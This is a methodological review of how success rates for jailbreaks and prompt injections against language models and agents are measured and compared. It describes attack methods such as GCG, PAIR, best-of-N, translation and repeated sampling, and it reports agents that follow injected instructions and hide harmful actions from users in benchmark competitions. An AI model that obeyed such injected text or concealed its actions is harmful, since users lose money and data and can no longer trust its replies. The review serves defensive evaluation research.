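Phrase matching overrated the jailbreaks and tended to rank the worse ones higher. Souly and colleagues found a likely reason by applying 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model without safety training. Dolphin would have answered without a jailbreak, so any drop in quality had to come from the jailbreak. The jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals in other models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse, and also lowered GPT-4o's scores on harmless exam questions. One published attack, which translated requests into Scots Gaelic, reportedly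 succeeded 43% of the time against GPT-4. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce it, the full answers were mostly vague or incoherent.

HarmBench and StrongREJECT can score the same answer differently without either being wrong. If a model writes malware that doesn't run, its safety training has failed, but the attacker has gained little. A developer testing the safety training needs HarmBench's definition of success, while someone estimating the risk of misuse needs StrongREJECT's.

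### An audit of flagged answers

These checks used a limited set of models and attacks, and a judge may do worse on others. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested this with 6,642 human labels. The audit used 100 of HarmBench's requests and four open models: Gemma 3 in two sizes (1 billion and 27 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and Qwen3 (32 billion). It used five kinds of attack:

- **Direct requests**, with repeated sampling of the answers.
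- **GCG**, a gradient search for added text that makes an agreeing first phrase likely.
- **GCG-REINFORCE**, the version of that search by Geisler and colleagues that optimises a judge's score.
- **Best-of-N**, which tries up to 10,000 random variations of a request and keeps the answer that a judge rates most harmful.
- **PAIR**, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request.

StrongREJECT's trained model scored every answer, and people labelled only those that it scored above 0.5. The researchers labelled 2,370 answers themselves and hired labellers for the other 4,272. Labels ran from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and answers labelled 3 (partial compliance with caveats) or higher counted as harmful. The researchers reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' decisions and agreed with 95% of them.

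The audit then tested Aegis-Guard, HarmBench, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3 as judges on a subset of 2,746 answers. Half the answers for each combination of model and attack were harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Individual judges' accuracies included 51%, 54% and 59%. On answers to direct requests, the HarmBench judge was right 45% of the time for Llama and 58% for the larger Gemma.

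Moving the threshold at which a judge calls an answer harmful didn't solve the problem. On Llama's answers, JailJudge's AUC was between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack, where guessing would give 0.5. Combining judges didn't help much either, because they made the same mistakes. On answers that all the other judges got wrong, the remaining judge's accuracy fell as low as 17%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* estimated the effect of judge errors on published results by multiplying each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people also considered harmful. In one comparison, this correction moved best-of-N from the highest success rate to the lowest. An attack that makes thousands of attempts gives the judge thousands of chances to raise a false alarm, and a single false alarm counts as a success. The paper therefore recommends collecting several flagged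 answers for each request instead of stopping at the first.

People also rated answers from late in an attack's search as no more harmful than answers from early in it. Attacks that optimise a judge's score may therefore end up exploiting the judge. But the audit's filter had already removed nearly all the refusals, so these labels can't show whether the search made refusals less common.

### Reading the audit's numbers

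The audit's title refers to accuracy on a selected set of answers. StrongREJECT's trained model had flagged every answer in the balanced subset, so its accuracy there would be exactly 50%, however accurate it was on other answers. Any judge that flags mostly the same answers would also score close to 50%.

Suppose an attack produces 1,000 answers: 900 plain refusals, 50 harmful answers, and 50 harmless answers that look harmful. A judge that flags the last two groups as harmful classifies 950 answers correctly, so its overall accuracy is 95%. If people label only the 100 flagged answers, they will find that 50 are harmful, so a success reported by this judge has a 50% chance of being real.

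*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) found that judges agreed with people much more often on answers that had not been selected in this way. On 400 answers that included refusals, agreement was 88.3% for HarmBench, 89.5% for StrongREJECT's rubric and 92.3% for JADES, which splits a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. On a second set of 330 answers without refusals, agreement was 93.0% for StrongREJECT and 95.2% for JADES, so removing refusals does not by itself reduce judges to chance. The harmless answers in the audit were harder to judge because one judge had already misclassified each of them, though the two studies also used different models, attacks and labelling rules.

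A judge with high accuracy can still have a high rate of false alarms. Only 73 of the 330 answers in the second set were successful jailbreaks, so a judge that labelled every answer a failure would be right 78% of the time. The JailbreakBench judge was right 85.5% of the time, but more than a third of the answers it flagged as successful were failures. Mu also notes that each of the two datasets came from a paper that proposed one of the judges, so the labels may reflect the assumptions built into that judge.

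The labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* measure whether the model intended to comply, not whether its answer was accurate. Instructions that wouldn't work could still count as harmful, so even the corrected success rates may overstate how much the attacks would help a criminal.

Some of the paper's figures also conflict. It gives the number of labels as both 6,442 and 6,642, but only the second matches the total of the two groups of labels. It refers to both four and five attacks, and gives the judges' average accuracy as both 57% and 53%. More seriously, it reports 1,437 harmful answers as 78% of the total, although 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. The paper also reports that the number of answers falls steadily from level 1 to level 5. If so, levels 1 and 2 contain at least 40% of the answers, so 78% cannot be harmful. The 22% figure is therefore probably right, which would mean that almost four in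 five flagged answers were false alarms.

### How judge errors change a success rate

The effect of a judge's mistakes on the reported rate depends on their direction. Let a be the true success rate. The judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes it flags, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures it flags. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the expected result:

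expected measured rate = TPR · a + FPR · (1 − a).

They use this to show how two equally vulnerable systems can appear different. An attack has a true success rate of 0.5 on both, and the judge is 80% accurate on both:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| True-positive rate | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| False-positive rate | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
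| Expected measured rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |

For A, the measured rate is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46. For B, it is 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60. System B looks 14 percentage points more vulnerable because the judge more readily labels its answers harmful. A larger test would only increase confidence in this false difference.

In practice, judges make more errors on some systems than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive safe answers for harmful ones, but rarely made this error with other models. The same problem can affect comparisons between attacks. Some attacks add meaningless text that confuses the model, and judges may be more likely to mistake its confused answers for harmful ones.

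A high success rate is weak evidence about safety when the requests aren't clearly harmful, even if the judge scores every response correctly. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that another study had classed as breaking OpenAI's rules on political activity. They found that complying would clearly break the rules for one request and clearly not for two, and that the other seven were borderline.

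### Correcting the measured rate

If the judge's error rates are known, solving the formula for a gives

a = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

The corrected value is (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 = 0.5 for A and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.5 for B, so the false difference disappears. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) takes this correction from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. It estimates the error rates from a calibration set, a sample of answers that both people and the judge have labelled.

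*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler but incomplete correction, which multiplies the measured rate by the judge's precision. For system A, the judge flags 46% of answers, and 38% of all answers are both flagged and truly harmful, so the corrected rate is 38%. This removes the false alarms but leaves out the harmful answers that the judge missed. The audit couldn't estimate how many were missed because nobody had labelled the answers that the first judge passed as safe.

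The full correction fails if the true-positive and false-positive rates are equal, because it then divides by zero. Such a judge flags harmful and harmless answers equally often, so its verdicts contain no information about a. If the two rates are merely close, small errors in estimating them become large errors in the result. With a very large test and a calibration set of m harmful and m harmless answers, the standard error of the corrected rate is about

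√[ (a² · TPR(1 − TPR) + (1 − a)² · FPR(1 − FPR)) / m ] / (TPR − FPR).

For system B with m = 100, the corrected rate is 50%, with a 95% margin of about 9 percentage points either way. For a judge with a true-positive rate of 0.55 and a false-positive rate of 0.45, the margin is about 69 points, so the rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. Reducing that margin to 9 points would take about 12,000 human labels, and a tester who could collect that many could have people judge the attacks instead.

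The judge's error rates must also be measured on answers like the ones being tested. If a tester calibrated the judge on system A and applied the correction to system B, the result would be (0.60 − 0.16)/0.60 = 0.73, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 0.60. Lee and colleagues favour this correction partly because it stays unbiased under some differences between the calibration set and the test, such as harmful answers being more common in one than in the other. But the judge's error rates must be the same in both, and the audit found that its judges' accuracy varied with the model and the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each system and each attack.

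### Checking a recorded outcome

Some attacks leave a result that a program can check. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates email, messaging, travel and banking applications. In these, an agent carries out a user's task while reading text that an attacker may have altered. A short program written for each of the attacker's goals then checks the application, for example to see whether the agent sent an email or transferred money. The researchers decided against using a language model as the judge because injected text that takes over the agent might take over the judge too.

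The benchmark has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Pairing every task with every goal in the same application gives 629 test cases. For each agent, it reports three numbers:

- the share of user tasks completed without an attack;
- the share of test cases in which the agent completes the user's task and does nothing the attacker wanted; and
- the share of test cases in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal.

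The strongest single attack in the original experiments succeeded against GPT-4o in 47.7% of cases. The rate fell to 7.5% with a defence that let the agent choose its tools before it read any untrusted text. Both figures apply only to fixed attacks.

The checks give consistent results, but those results still need interpretation. One goal was to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal details to the attacker. The attack never achieved this goal against GPT-4o, although the agent often did one of the two things. The test counts that as a failed attack, even if the user's details were leaked. Weaker models also had lower attack success rates, partly because they couldn't carry out the attacker's instructions even when they tried. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that AgentDojo can give an agent the attacker's goal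 as an ordinary user request. If the agent fails at that too, its failure under attack isn't evidence of resistance.

An agent may also never see the attack. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* reports a small test on AgentDojo's banking tasks in which attacks succeeded in four of six runs. In the other two, the agent never opened the transaction history that contained the injected text. The attack succeeded every time the agent read it, so the 67% success rate partly reflects how often the agent opened that history. The test also confirmed that all four successful runs sent simulated money to the attacker, but it did not confirm that they revealed the account number the attacker was after.

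### Secret markers

Another exact test is to plant a unique string and search for it in the output. *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) uses such markers in three security games. In the first, a document contains a hidden instruction to output a marker. In the second, the model's input includes another customer's record with a secret marker in it, and an instruction to reveal the marker. In the third, a tool's output names a forbidden action, and the attack succeeds if the model proposes it.

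Every attack has a matching control with the same task but without the attacker's text. The adversary's advantage is the success rate with the attack minus the rate at which the marker appears in the controls. Alpay and Alpay ran eight attacks per game on two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, with each of six defence settings. With the controls, this made 576 runs. No marker appeared in any control, so the advantage equals the success rate. The table gives the number of successes in 16 attacks:

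| Defence | Hidden instruction | Another customer's secret | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | 15 |
| Marking the untrusted text | 1 | 9 | 11 |
| Filtering suspicious lines | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Removing other customers' records | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Removing forbidden actions | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Filtering, removal and marking combined | 0 | 0 | 0 |

There were 21 successes with the untrusted text marked and 18 with no defence, but a difference of three runs out of 48 could easily be chance. The hidden-instruction game can't show whether any defence works, because the attack failed even without one.

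Alpay and Alpay also record whether the defence removed the marker before the model read the input. Marking the text never removed it, so those results depend entirely on how the model behaves. The combined defence always removed it, and a model can't repeat a random string it never saw, except by chance. The zeros in the last row therefore show that the removal worked but don't show that the models resisted the attack.

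Because the test matches exact strings, a missing marker doesn't prove that the attack failed. The model might paraphrase a secret or propose a harmful action that has no marker. AgentDojo's checks are similarly limited to the goals that its designers wrote down. Unlike relative security, neither benchmark accounts for whether the attacker could have learned the same thing from an honest reply. The markers are also easier to remove than most real secrets. The combined defence deletes any string that looks like a marker, but a diagnosis or a planned merger can appear in ordinary words that such a filter would miss.

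## Evidence from deployed systems and real attackers

An exact test can still measure a goal that no real attacker has. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, made this criticism of research on defending image classifiers. In well over fifty papers, the attacker received a random picture and had to keep the altered version within a small distance of the original. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service that faced such an attacker and couldn't find a convincing example.

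### Five attack spaces

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they are free to submit:

- **Indistinguishable change:** the attacker receives an input and may alter it only in ways that people can't detect.
- **Content-preserving change:** the attacker receives an input and may alter it in any way that keeps its content. A photograph of a particular person must still clearly show that person.
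- **Non-suspicious input:** the attacker may submit anything that looks real to a human observer, such as a disguise that doesn't alert a guard.
- **Content-constrained input:** the attacker may submit anything that carries a certain content, such as an advertisement in a spam email or working malicious code.
- **Unconstrained input:** the attacker may submit anything at all, like a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition.

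Suppose someone illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match on a website that uses software to detect and block such streams. The attack succeeds if the software doesn't recognise the match and viewers can still enjoy it. The viewers also want the stream to stay up, so they accept cropping, a wide border or a recording of a television screen, which are tricks of the kind pirates already use.

A distance bound excludes most of these changes. For example, if a border covers a tenth of a 224 by 224 pixel colour picture and changes every colour value it covers by half its range, the change has a Euclidean length of about 61. That is 20 times the radius at which randomised smoothing certified only 12% of ImageNet pictures.

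Other common examples also fit the small-change rules poorly. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag over it. An attacker may not need to change anything. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary pictures and hopes the classifier gets one wrong. Many defences make this easier because they raise the error rate on unaltered pictures. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 12.7% of unaltered pictures, compared with 4.8% for the ordinary network.

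### Whether small changes still matter

One reply is that resistance to small changes is necessary even if it isn't sufficient, which is close to how Carlini and colleagues defend distance bounds. Gilmer and colleagues agree that an invisible change always preserves the content, so an attacker who is allowed to make visible changes is also allowed to make invisible ones.

They also showed that such resistance isn't sufficient. They took the best defence against small changes to pictures of handwritten digits, also by Mądry and colleagues, and let the attacker alter the background freely as long as the digit stayed readable. The attack succeeded on every picture. A cruder attack, which drew a random line across the picture, needed a median of six tries to succeed.

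A model needs to resist small changes to its input only if an attacker can make them. Some studies of malware scanners add small changes to the features that the scanner extracts from a file, such as byte counts. Mohaisen and Chen (2019), in *Computer Systems Have 99 Problems, Let's Not Make Machine Learning Another One*, call this unrealistic because it assumes that the attacker can change data inside the scanner. An attacker who instead alters the file to produce those features may break the program. If no working program has a given set of features, the scanner's mistake on that set is harmless.

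Ian Goodfellow, one of the authors of the 2018 critique, disagreed with part of it. He argued that developers should weigh ordinary accuracy against accuracy under attack according to how often they expect an attacker. Suppose a share p of inputs comes from attackers, and a defence gains G points of accuracy on those inputs but loses L points on the rest. It raises overall accuracy if

p > L / (L + G).

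Mądry and colleagues' defended CIFAR-10 network is 7.9 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network on unaltered pictures (L). It is about 45.8 points more accurate on attacked pictures (G) if the ordinary network gets all of them wrong. The defence is then worthwhile if attackers supply more than about 15% of the inputs. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious and assumes that attackers make only small changes.

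### How real attackers differ

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) studied what attackers do in practice. They searched the AI Incident Database, a collection of reported AI failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They also obtained data from a security company whose neural network detects phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the network gave inconclusive results for about 9,000 pages, which experts had to check by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, Apruzzese and colleagues found tricks that have been known for decades.

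This sample might have missed the most successful attacks. It contained pages near the detector's decision boundary, but an optimised attack can make a model confidently wrong, as Carlini and Wagner's did. A finished page also doesn't show how its author designed it. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that some attackers may compute gradients, but write that "we cannot prove it (yet)".

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade an intrusion detector, so this isn't an independent finding. The reason it gives is that outsiders normally can't see a deployed detector's gradients or send it queries.

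Real attackers also have to defeat a whole system. Facebook's spam detector, another of Apruzzese and colleagues' case studies, has four layers that mix machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block attacks that rely on large numbers of attempts, and few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The system doesn't respond immediately, so spammers may not know which action led to their detection, or even that a model was involved. An attack that needs thousands of immediate outputs from the model would be hard to carry out against this system.

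Researchers often measure the effort behind an attack by counting queries, which can be misleading. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last. The third-placed team used 608 and submitted first, so someone who wanted quick results might have preferred its approach. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted people's time.

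The papers also used the same terms for different threat models. Some "white-box" attackers knew the training data and others didn't. One "black-box" attacker had no access to similar data, while another had models already trained for the same task.

### What practitioners report

*The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021) cites a survey in which almost 90% of companies and government bodies said they weren't equipped to protect their machine-learning models. When researchers asked practitioners whether they secured their models, a typical reply was "Why do so?" These answers could mean that attacks on models are rare, but organisations that don't look for attacks are also unlikely to notice them.

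Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, compared the threat models of the six most studied attacks with how organisations use AI. They note that researchers often study a model in isolation, whereas in practice it is one part of a larger pipeline, as with Facebook's spam detector.

### Prompt injections on the public web

Prompt injections are easier to observe than gradient searches because attackers often leave them on public pages. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari et al. (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They checked the matches, partly by hand, to exclude pages that only discuss injections, such as tutorials. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Results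 from two other search services brought the total to 15,387, about half of the original matches.

Few of these injections resemble the attacks in benchmarks, where the goal might be to steal money or private data. The most common template, with 3,504 instances, instructs the model to return random numbers. About 4,000 injections are meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, 3,000 to identify AI visitors, and 1,500 to improve someone's reputation. Site operators wrote 81% of the injections in the Common Crawl data. A test that counts every obeyed injection as a successful attack would put a publisher's attempt to protect its articles in the same category as theft.

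The injections were also mostly crude, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of them. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing injections. The models followed the injected instructions at most 8% of the time when given plain text, and between 0.2% and 1.1% of the time when the input kept the page's structure. These low rates apply only to crude injections. The adaptive attacks in the retests by Nasr and colleagues succeeded far more often.

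Google reached similar conclusions from its own scan of Common Crawl in 2026. According to SecurityWeek, it found pranks, attempts to deter AI agents, attempts to influence search results and some malicious attacks. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's description of injections that would try to delete all the files on a user's machine, which Google considers unlikely to succeed. Both scans searched the same archive for known patterns, so they could have missed the same attacks. Neither covered private emails or documents, and Google left out social media.

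Scans like these can show that people pursue a goal, but not how common each kind of attacker is. If an observer detects 90% of 1,000 crude attackers and 1% of 1,000 careful ones, the observer sees 900 crude attackers and 10 careful ones, so careful attackers seem to make up about 1% of the total instead of half. Zenity Labs' *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* describes another method, a network of decoy AI agents that records how attackers probe them. Decoys can capture attacks that never appear on a public page, but only from attackers who find the decoys and mistake them for real targets.

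### A bounty for universal jailbreaks

Developers can also offer to pay people who successfully attack a system, which requires a rule for deciding who gets paid. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes such a bounty at Anthropic for a system that used classifiers to screen prompts and replies for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

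Sharma and colleagues were concerned that a chatbot could guide someone without expertise through a long technical process. That person would need reliable, detailed answers to many questions, so the researchers defined a universal jailbreak as a strategy that gets detailed harmful answers to the vast majority of questions in a domain.

They turned this definition into a test with ten fixed questions. For each question, they collected answers from a model without safeguards and used them to write a rubric, a list of points that a detailed answer would cover. Another model scored the participants' answers against the rubric. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half the average for the unguarded model's answers.

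Anthropic invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 for each report. About 183 of them took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours and submitting 113 reports. No report succeeded on all ten questions, though nine reports succeeded on more than six. When answers had to match the full detail of the unguarded model, no report succeeded on more than five. Participants earned nothing extra for exceeding half the detail, so they might have done better on the stricter test with more incentive.

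The result depends on how many questions a jailbreak must work on to count as universal. A later paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), describes a universal jailbreak as a strategy that consistently works on "a majority" of questions. By that standard, the nine reports might count as universal jailbreaks at the half-detail threshold.

Participants also exploited the scoring. In some of the best-scoring reports, they reworded the questions until they seemed harmless, and in others they obtained very long answers that collected points through their length. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of these answers scored much higher than their usefulness warranted. Another report seemed to succeed on every question, but only because a programming error let text through after a classifier had flagged it. The researchers attributed this to the deployment,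 not the classifiers, but a real attacker could also have exploited the error.

The tested system was also impractical because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A later version, trained to block information about chemical weapons, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, but the bounty participants hadn't attacked that version.

### Later bounties

Cunningham and colleagues tested newer systems with eight questions. They defined a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that succeeds on more than five of them at the half-detail threshold, and divided the number found by the number of queries:

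| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 |
| Two-stage version of the combined classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

The combined classifier's rate is less than half that of the separate ones, but the counts are small. If the first two systems were equally vulnerable and the 15 discoveries fell at random among the queries, the combined classifier would have two or fewer of them about a quarter of the time. The third test used different questions and a different payment scheme, so its rate isn't strictly comparable.

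No participant found one attack that got the two-stage system to answer all eight questions in about as much detail as an unguarded model would. But experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. The final system in the paper added a check on the model's internal activity. It flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, and no one found a universal jailbreak for it in more than 1,700 hours of testing.

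### Public competitions for attacking agents

Two large competitions tested agents in simulated workplaces. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the first, and Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report the second:

| | 2025 competition | 2026 competition |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
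| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | about 272,000 |
| Successes | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Success condition | The agent breaks a stated rule | The agent does what the attacker wants and, in most scenarios, hides it from the user |

In one scenario from 2025, an agent working as a medical clerk was allowed to discuss only the current user's records, and the attacker won by obtaining another patient's records. Other goals included making an agent produce forbidden content, take a forbidden action or adopt a harmful objective. Automated judges gave the first verdict, and participants could appeal to human experts at government AI institutes.

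The success rate in the 2025 results varies widely with the unit counted. About 3.4% of attempts succeeded. The paper reports an average of 12.7%, probably because it divides by user sessions, which can contain several attempts. Every model failed at least once in every scenario, so the rate by scenario was 100%. Attacks hidden in data that the agent read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

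Dziemian and colleagues also required concealment, because users usually see only an agent's final reply. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the reply revealed it. The share of successful attempts ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also met the conditions on the reply. The 16% figure may matter more to users who lose money, because they lose it whether or not the reply reveals the action.

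Newer models have since replaced those tested. Even at the time, the rates didn't estimate how often real attacks succeed, because participants could read the agent's conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to trigger. Real attackers seldom have this information. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks.

These averages include both good and bad attempts, so they are not an upper bound on what a skilled attacker could achieve. When the researchers reran the 44 selected attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the attacks succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against each of the other models.

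## Comparing definitions and success rates across studies

The success rate in the 2025 agent competition ranged from 3.4% to 100%, depending on the unit counted. A difference between one of these figures and another study's may therefore reflect the way of counting rather than the systems tested. To determine when such comparisons are justified, Chouldechova and colleagues draw on the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure loosely defined concepts such as democracy.

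### Two conditions for a comparison

Suppose one jailbreak succeeds on 65% of a list of harmful requests and another succeeds on 40%. The claim that the first jailbreak is better goes beyond the list, to requests and answers that nobody tested. Each measured rate is therefore an estimate of an underlying quantity, which Chouldechova and colleagues call the attack success probability. Three choices fix it:

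- the success criterion s, which says whether an answer to a request truly counts as undesirable;
- the distribution D of goals, meaning the requests an attacker might make; and
- the conditions, which include the attacker's knowledge, resources and permitted methods.

In the simplest case, the system L gives one answer L(P) to each request P, and the attack success probability is

Pr over P from D of [ s(L(P), P) = 1 ].

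In the experiment, a finite list of requests stands in for D and a judge stands in for s.

Two success rates are comparable if they measure the same kind of quantity (conceptual coherence) and each is a valid estimate of its own quantity (measurement validity). Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one fails the first condition, so a higher rate for the new drug wouldn't show that it is better. A larger sample helps with neither condition, because it reduces only random error.

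A comparison can be invalid even if both measurements use the same procedure. For example, if a developer trains a new version of a model on a benchmark's requests, the benchmark no longer measures the same thing for both versions. A valid comparison can also use different procedures. Comparing toxic speech in English and French requires one definition but a different test for each language.

### 392 chances against one

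Chouldechova and colleagues take their main case from a 2023 paper on Llama 2 by Huang and colleagues. Huang and colleagues proposed Generation Exploitation, which leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. They reported a success rate of 0.89, against 0.31 for GCG, which uses gradients to search for text to add to the request.

For each request, Generation Exploitation drew 392 answers, 8 under each of 49 settings. A scoring model picked the most promising answer, and a judge decided whether it was harmful. GCG ran for 500 steps, and then the model generated a single answer. Generation Exploitation's success rate therefore estimates roughly how often at least one of 392 answers succeeds, while GCG's estimates how often a single answer does.

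If each answer independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K answers is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 0.01, a method would score about 98% when one success in K = 392 attempts is enough, but only 1% when the score is the average success rate per attempt.

The two figures don't show which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a more even test that would count GCG as successful if any of 392 intermediate versions of its added text worked. Even that test would not equalise the attackers' effort. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) points out that attacks that collect the same number of answers can need very different amounts of computation, because some also calculate gradients or call other models.

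### Why the average isn't enough

Huang and colleagues had also concluded that some settings make a model more vulnerable. To check this, Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 answers to each of 100 requests under every setting. On the larger of two Llama 2 chat models, the success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% under almost all settings. The chance that at least one of the 49 answers succeeded rose with the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are.

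An invented example shows how this can happen. At a low temperature, a model might always comply with 20 of 100 requests and never with the other 80. At a high temperature, it might comply with every request 20% of the time. The single-answer rate is 20% in both cases. With 49 answers per request, the rate is still 20% in the first case but almost 100% in the second. The real change was less extreme, but it went the same way: many requests that had almost never succeeded moved to a small chance of success, while many others became less likely to succeed. (On the smaller model, the single-answer rate rose more clearly with temperature.)

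Sending a model the same request many times is itself an attack, and a new jailbreak should have to beat it. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaks on eight models, counting a success if any of about 50 attempts worked. For their baseline, they sent each unaltered request only once, and 31% succeeded on the smaller Llama 2 chat model. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests to that model 50 times each at a high temperature, 83% succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had a published rate of 88%, and most of the others were below 60%.

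The 83% and the 88% come from different judges, so the five-point gap can't be read as the jailbreak's advantage. Chouldechova and colleagues expect that the two judges would mostly agree, but there is some reason to doubt this. Their judge was a classifier released by Huang and colleagues, and Nguyen and colleagues later found that its verdicts differed greatly from those of a language model with a scoring rubric.

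Repeated sampling also multiplies a judge's false alarms, as it did for best-of-N. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, then with 50 harmless answers per request, it will flag at least one for 39% of requests. Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test on the same Llama 2 model, sampling 100 answers to each of 50 unaltered requests at a moderate temperature. Matching refusal phrases gave a success rate of 100%, while the rubric gave 50%. Some of the answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request. With a single answer per request, both methods had given 0%, so even by the stricter measure, one refusal is weak evidence of what a persistent user could obtain.

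### One name for several quantities

Papers also use the same label for different ways of combining attempts. Chu and colleagues use "Top-1" for the share of requests on which at least one attack prompt works. The paper on GPTFuzzer, an automated jailbreak, uses "Top-1" for the success rate of the one prompt that works on the most requests. If ten prompts each work on a different tenth of the requests, the first definition gives 100% and the second gives 10%.

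The best prompt's measured success rate also depends on whether the attacker chose it using the same requests on which it is scored. Suppose 100 prompts all have a true success rate of 10%, and a tester tries each on the same 50 requests. If their results vary independently, the best will probably score above 20% by luck. On new requests, it would score about 10%.

Nguyen and colleagues showed that the number of attempts can reverse a ranking of attacks. They tested eight jailbreaks on three open models with 50 requests. On Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewords the request succeeded 64% of the time, while DeepInception, which wraps the request in a fictional story, succeeded 32% of the time. But the rewording attack was allowed up to 25 answers per request and DeepInception only one. With a limit of five answers each, DeepInception led by 50 percentage points. That limit also cut the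 rewording attack from five separate searches to one, so it's unclear how much of the reversal came from the number of answers.

The choice of judge changed the order just as much. These are averages over the three models for five of the attacks:

| Attack | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
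| Rewording | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation ranks first of the eight attacks when success is measured by the absence of refusal phrases, and last when it is measured by the rubric. Persuasion, which surrounds the request with arguments for complying, moves from seventh to first. Nguyen and colleagues read Vicuna's selected answers to the translated requests and found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English, which contains no refusal but gives the attacker no new information.

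DeepInception's results show that none of the three judges is consistently the strictest. The rubric is not a proven standard, because Nguyen and colleagues applied it with a different model from the one its developers had checked against human judgments. With 50 requests, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, and the paper does not claim statistical significance. But the gap of more than 90 points for translation is far too large to be due to chance.

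### Requests that aren't harmful

A test can also fail to measure its goal because it uses the wrong requests. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests, ten in each of 16 categories, meant to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. Without any jailbreak, these requests succeeded between 31% and 52% of the time, depending on the model. In some categories, such as adult content, the rate was as high as 80 to 94%.

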